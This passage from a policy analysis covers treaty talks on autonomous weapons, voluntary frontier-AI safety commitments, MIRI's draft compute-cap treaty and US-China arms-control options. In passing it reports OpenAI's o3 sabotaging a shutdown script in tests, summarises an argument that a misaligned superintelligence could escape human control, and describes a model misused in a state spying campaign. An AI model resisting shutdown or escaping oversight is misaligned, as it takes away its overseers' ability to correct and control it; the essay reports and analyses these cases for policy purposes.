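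Washington is right that a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could miss some of the most important military uses of AI. But that is because of how states have defined the subject, and they could also write a binding treaty on decision-support software. The Declaration covers more uses, but it gave outsiders no way to find out whether American commanders had followed it in Iran. There is also little difference between advice and autonomy when humans approve strikes very quickly. According to investigative reports cited by the Guardian, the US military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Many people can share that work, but a rule that only requires a human to approve each strike would allow reviews lasting seconds.

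### Russia and China

Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that new restrictions are premature. It also rejects the emphasis on human control. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said at the UN in May 2023, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." By November 2026, Russia also objected to the word "negotiate".

China's position is harder to pin down. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. A Chinese working paper of 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

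- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- No one can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

On the most natural reading, the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so adding an off switch would exempt a weapon. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own side. China could therefore support a binding ban without giving up much, and the ban would do little to reassure other states. The ICRC's bans would cover many more weapons, including drones that target people, even if they have an off switch.

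China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one in November 2026, according to the Guardian. A few weeks earlier, it had abstained on a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Hiebert calls China's stance strategically ambiguous and notes that its military is trying to automate nearly every aspect of warfare.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's members had to decide at a Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, what would come next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise that allowed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States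 asked for five years to work on a non-binding text.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

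European governments were divided. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), fifty states, including Ireland, Italy, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, but Britain did not join them. Yet the Guardian's account of the conference lists France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, so their support for binding law may be weaker than the October statement suggests.

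Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. The conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes earlier meetings at which some states also used procedural arguments to prevent substantial debate.

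By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted that many governments in favour. But the CCW works by consensus, so 98 supporters could not overrule one opponent. By Thursday evening delegations had put every operative part of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, the UN's sign for disputed wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the final night:

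- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- Supporters then gave ground in stages, first to a plain "protocol", next to an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and finally to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions.
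- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith, but said American delegates, who also opposed a binding mandate, were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

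The mandate adopted by the conference gives the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must again work by consensus, so any member can block that recommendation in 2028. It will meet for 20 days in all, fewer than under any of the three rival plans.

The mandate still goes further than the previous one, which asked only for the "elements" of an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni said the next phase would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows under regulation, according to *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency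 俄羅斯衛星通訊社. If he is right, bans could return to the text, though Russia and the United States have given up nothing by agreeing to discuss them.

### What the votes and polls measure

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference ended, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The vote was for "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so it does not show that 163 governments want a treaty. The count of 98 is a better guide to support for binding law.

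The majority has not grown either. The same committee passed Austria's first resolution in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions. That text mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, so supporters have kept their numbers while asking for more. However, they have lost the vote of the United States, which supported the 2023 resolution.

Public opinion appears to favour limits. In the most useful poll, Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries online in late 2020. Ipsos described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted them with drones whose targets humans choose, and asked how people felt about using such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour. The poll is old, and Ipsos did not ask about a treaty. The polling company Dynata asked about one in October 2026, in a survey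 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, and found 94 per cent support in Britain. But the question was about a treaty to "control" AI weapons, which is much easier to support than a ban.

### Leaving the CCW: the landmine precedent

After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines faced the same choice in 1996, when the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate on their own, and they signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa 14 months later. More than 160 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join.

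Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty say it changed the conduct of states that never joined. The American record gives them some support. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 Barack Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. But Washington had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the stigma against mines partly caused the ban as well as resulting from it. American restraint was also reversible. Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which also never joined, has laid mines in Ukraine on a vast scale since its invasion in 2022.

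Members' commitment also weakened once they felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty. Because the treaty was legally binding, they had to go through their parliaments and then wait six months, which delayed their exit but did not prevent it. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to restrict by treaty than anti-personnel mines. Most armies could manage without mines in 1997, but armed forces now expect autonomy to become more valuable. Violations may also be harder to prove, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a human chose its target, while a mine stays in the ground as evidence of who broke the rules. Horowitz warned in February 2026 that UN talks on binding rules risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

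A treaty without the major powers could still set a standard for its members and make it harder for their companies to sell autonomous weapons. It would help a state less if that state's rivals stayed outside. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument about Japan, which would be bound while North Korea, Russia and perhaps China were not. Ukraine may face the same problem. In November 2026, The Guardian listed Ukraine among the states open to a protocol on autonomous weapons. Sixteen months earlier, Ukraine had announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which does not let a member withdraw in the middle of a war.

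## Frontier AI: whether voluntary measures can restrain a race

Governments decide whether to field autonomous weapons, but private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most CBMs for frontier AI therefore need companies to take part. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on what such measures could be, with participants from Anthropic, Microsoft and several think tanks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the results, which address roughly these risks:

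| Measure | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Crisis hotlines | A government mistakes an AI failure for an attack |
| Incident sharing | One developer repeats a mistake that another kept quiet about |
| Model and system cards, which document a model's abilities and limits | Users, including armed forces, trust a model with tasks it does badly |
| Content provenance and watermarks | A faked video passes for a real one in a crisis |
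| Joint red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws | A model helps someone build a weapon |
| Table-top exercises | Officials have never rehearsed an AI crisis when a real one comes |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Developers cannot compare how dangerous their models are |

Companies can adopt many of these measures without helping their competitors. Shoker and colleagues point out that research on making a model safe is partly separate from research on making it more capable, and that AI companies already publish some of their safety work. But none of these measures stops a company from training a more powerful model, so if the model itself is the danger, its developer has to be willing to stop. The workshop participants were mainly concerned with accidental wars, the spread of unconventional weapons and human rights abuses.

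### What companies promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made safety commitments, and four more joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

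By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models, gives two of the eight partial credit, IBM for summarising its existing practices and Samsung for publishing a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

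The twelve published safety frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. Several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. However, the scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

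Companies seem more likely to keep voluntary commitments that demand less of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model.

Some of these promises now have legal force without a treaty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. But each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less.

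### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it declines to do alone.

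Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

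Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic concedes that this situation had not arisen when it withdrew the promise.

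Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which has no exception for companies whose competitors keep developing AI. But the pledge lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did.

The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's own account, but it fits the rest of the record. Voluntary rules have led companies to adopt safeguards that let them keep competing, but no company has yet given up its place in the race because of one.

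Anthropic also kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. A company in an assurance game would make that kind of offer. But no one can currently give Anthropic that confidence.

### The argument for an enforced halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI also want binding international limits. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, worked on *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that would ban AI development above a set amount of computing power. Their shared argument has five steps:

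1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may soon succeed.
2. No one knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend. Automated training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and engineers cannot read a goal in them or write one in.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could escape human control and kill everyone, including people in the country that built it.
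4. One developer is enough to cause this, so restraint by most of them does not remove the danger.
5. Each developer has a reason to continue, because it wants the benefits of the next model and expects others to build superintelligence anyway.

If all five steps are right, only an enforced halt that covers everyone would work. The second and third are the most disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%. MIRI replies that even a 10% chance would justify a halt.

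The fifth step is much less controversial, since Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for dropping its pledge. The fourth step means that reassurance gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a company will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will. It needs to be 67% sure of a single rival, but about 92% sure of each of five rivals who decide independently.

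### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China agree first and then bring in other countries. Their draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and measures hardware against the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip.

| Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| New training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; from 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
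| Existing models | No further training above 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research | Controls or bans on work towards more capable general-purpose AI, or towards more efficient AI chips |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and similar pressure, with cyber or military attacks as a last resort |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up its large clusters or disables them |

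The proposed limit on training compute would let people go on using existing models but stop companies from training new ones on the same scale. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

The limits on chips and on training fit together, because an undeclared cluster of legal size would take years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them can do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. No training run keeps chips fully busy, and at 40% use the cluster would do 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a second and need about 158 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% use and 8-bit precision, at which the chips run twice as fast.

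Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes the small cluster five years to train today would take 20 months with the methods available a year from now, and about ten weeks with those available in three years. To keep the training time at five years, the treaty would have to cut its limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so within about five years the limit would apply to ordinary PCs.

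This is why the draft restricts research. That restriction is its most intrusive feature and the hardest to enforce. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

### What inspectors could check

Within 120 days, each state would have to give an international body a register of its large clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. The state would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could check new chips against factory records, because few companies make the most advanced ones. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture them. China's own chip industry is a growing exception.

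At a declared data centre, inspectors would need to distinguish training, which the treaty limits, from running existing models, which it allows. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so slow cables could prevent it. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Eventually, chips might have built-in mechanisms to report their activity or block forbidden work, but that technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state were still two to five years away, and they would want inspectors permanently on site until then.

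Undeclared data centres are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would break the 10²⁴ limit in about a month but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. Verification could therefore probably detect an attempt to overtake the frontier through computing power alone, but it could easily miss smaller violations, which become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

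Checking the research ban would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But existing AI models can also do research, on chips that the draft treaty would allow them to use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think models were clearly good enough at research for this to matter much, but that is no longer a safe assumption. They already thought it was much easier to detect the training of a new model than to check what an old one is used for.

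Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more pessimistic about verification. Cold War inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will do harm. They suggest that it may be too early for arms control and that CBMs could come first. Their objection about verification applies less to MIRI's treaty, which relies on counting chips and computing operations because no one can reliably measure how dangerous a system is.

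### Who would hold the United States and China to it?

MIRI's draft includes a design for an international body, which Scher and colleagues have also published in academic proceedings. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and test new models. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee it, and each member could veto its decisions.

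Most states would have practical reasons to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Outsiders would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and would face sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence.

These incentives would work less well on the two founders. The council acts by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had cheated, much as Russia could block decisions in Geneva. Each would be restrained by the prospect that the other would restart the race or attack its data centres. The draft allows such attacks, with conditions, even on a state that has withdrawn. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so hotlines and advance warning would be at least as necessary under a treaty with this clause as they are now.

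### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also think China favours controls because it is behind, and slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They argue that verification would not work because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference. (They note that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument.) They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the means to compete, especially chips and the machines that make them.

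The phishing example is a good argument against a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one against a limit on training, which inspectors would check through the hardware. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, but their policy depends on knowing where chips go. They describe how poorly chips are tracked at present, citing an alleged fraud in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips and attempts by Chinese organisations to access other restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggling on that scale would undermine both export controls and a treaty.

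Export controls have the clear advantage of not needing China's consent, but they do nothing about an American company that loses control of its own model. Dodge and Hochberg mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and they call finding a way to control the spread of such capabilities "incredibly important". Yet they recommend building more powerful models as quickly as possible. That makes sense only if falling behind China is more dangerous than the models are, and they do not compare the two dangers.

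### Safety in parallel, Track II and red lines

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agrees that a binding agreement with real force is probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and tells the other something about how it does so. They could share ways of testing whether a model can design a pathogen or evade human control. Sheehan would accept sharing a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer even if it also made the model 2% more capable.

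None of this requires either side to trust the other's promises. Sheehan thinks experts who question each other at length can tell whether the other side has worked seriously on a risk. Without such contact, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety and may cut its own precautions to keep up. This is the strongest case for CBMs on frontier AI, because the approach needs only measures that a government would want anyway. Sheehan's approach does not help if safety requires a country to stop while its rival continues, and he accepts that it "might well prove insufficient".

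He would leave less sensitive subjects to Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without representing their governments. At one such meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things.

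Scientists can agree on a list of red lines for AI more easily than governments can, partly because they cannot commit anyone to it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and that roughly four of the intrusions had succeeded. Whether the campaign crossed the scientists' red line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts and how much human help is allowed, and the scientists had no body that could decide.

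### If both governments feared losing control

Dodge and Hochberg assume that each government would rather win the race than see both sides stop. A government that took MIRI's warning seriously might not, and the race would then become a problem of assurance. Take the earlier game in which racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint 4. Now suppose that if either side races, there is a 10% chance that AI escapes control, at a cost of 20 to both. The average payoffs to one side are:

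| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 4 | −2 |
| Race | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Each side now does better to hold back if its rival does, but still does better to race if its rival races. Each would hold back if it were at least 55% sure that the other would too. If the chance of losing control were 5%, each would have to be 88% sure, and below 4% the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The numbers are made up, but greater fear of losing control always lowers the confidence each side needs.

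CBMs could supply some of that confidence, but they could not easily show that the fear was real, since a government that wanted its rival to slow down would also claim to be afraid. A government would be more convincing if it let foreign inspectors count its chips, because a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose from inspections. Both governments would also have to restrain their own companies, and eventually other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up with the frontier.

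Neither government has behaved as if it believed the danger was this great. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China signed the summit's declaration after staying out of the one in Seoul. But the Paris declaration committed it to very little. Public pressure might change how the two governments behave. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. However, the signatories were self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of what most people think.

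MIRI expects that governments would take smaller steps before agreeing to its treaty. In the path it sketches, the United States and China would first set up secure channels between senior AI officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would also test ways of verifying limits before agreeing to any. Notification would be useful practice, because each side would have to measure its own training runs, and the other could compare the declared figures with satellite images of data centres and records of chip sales.
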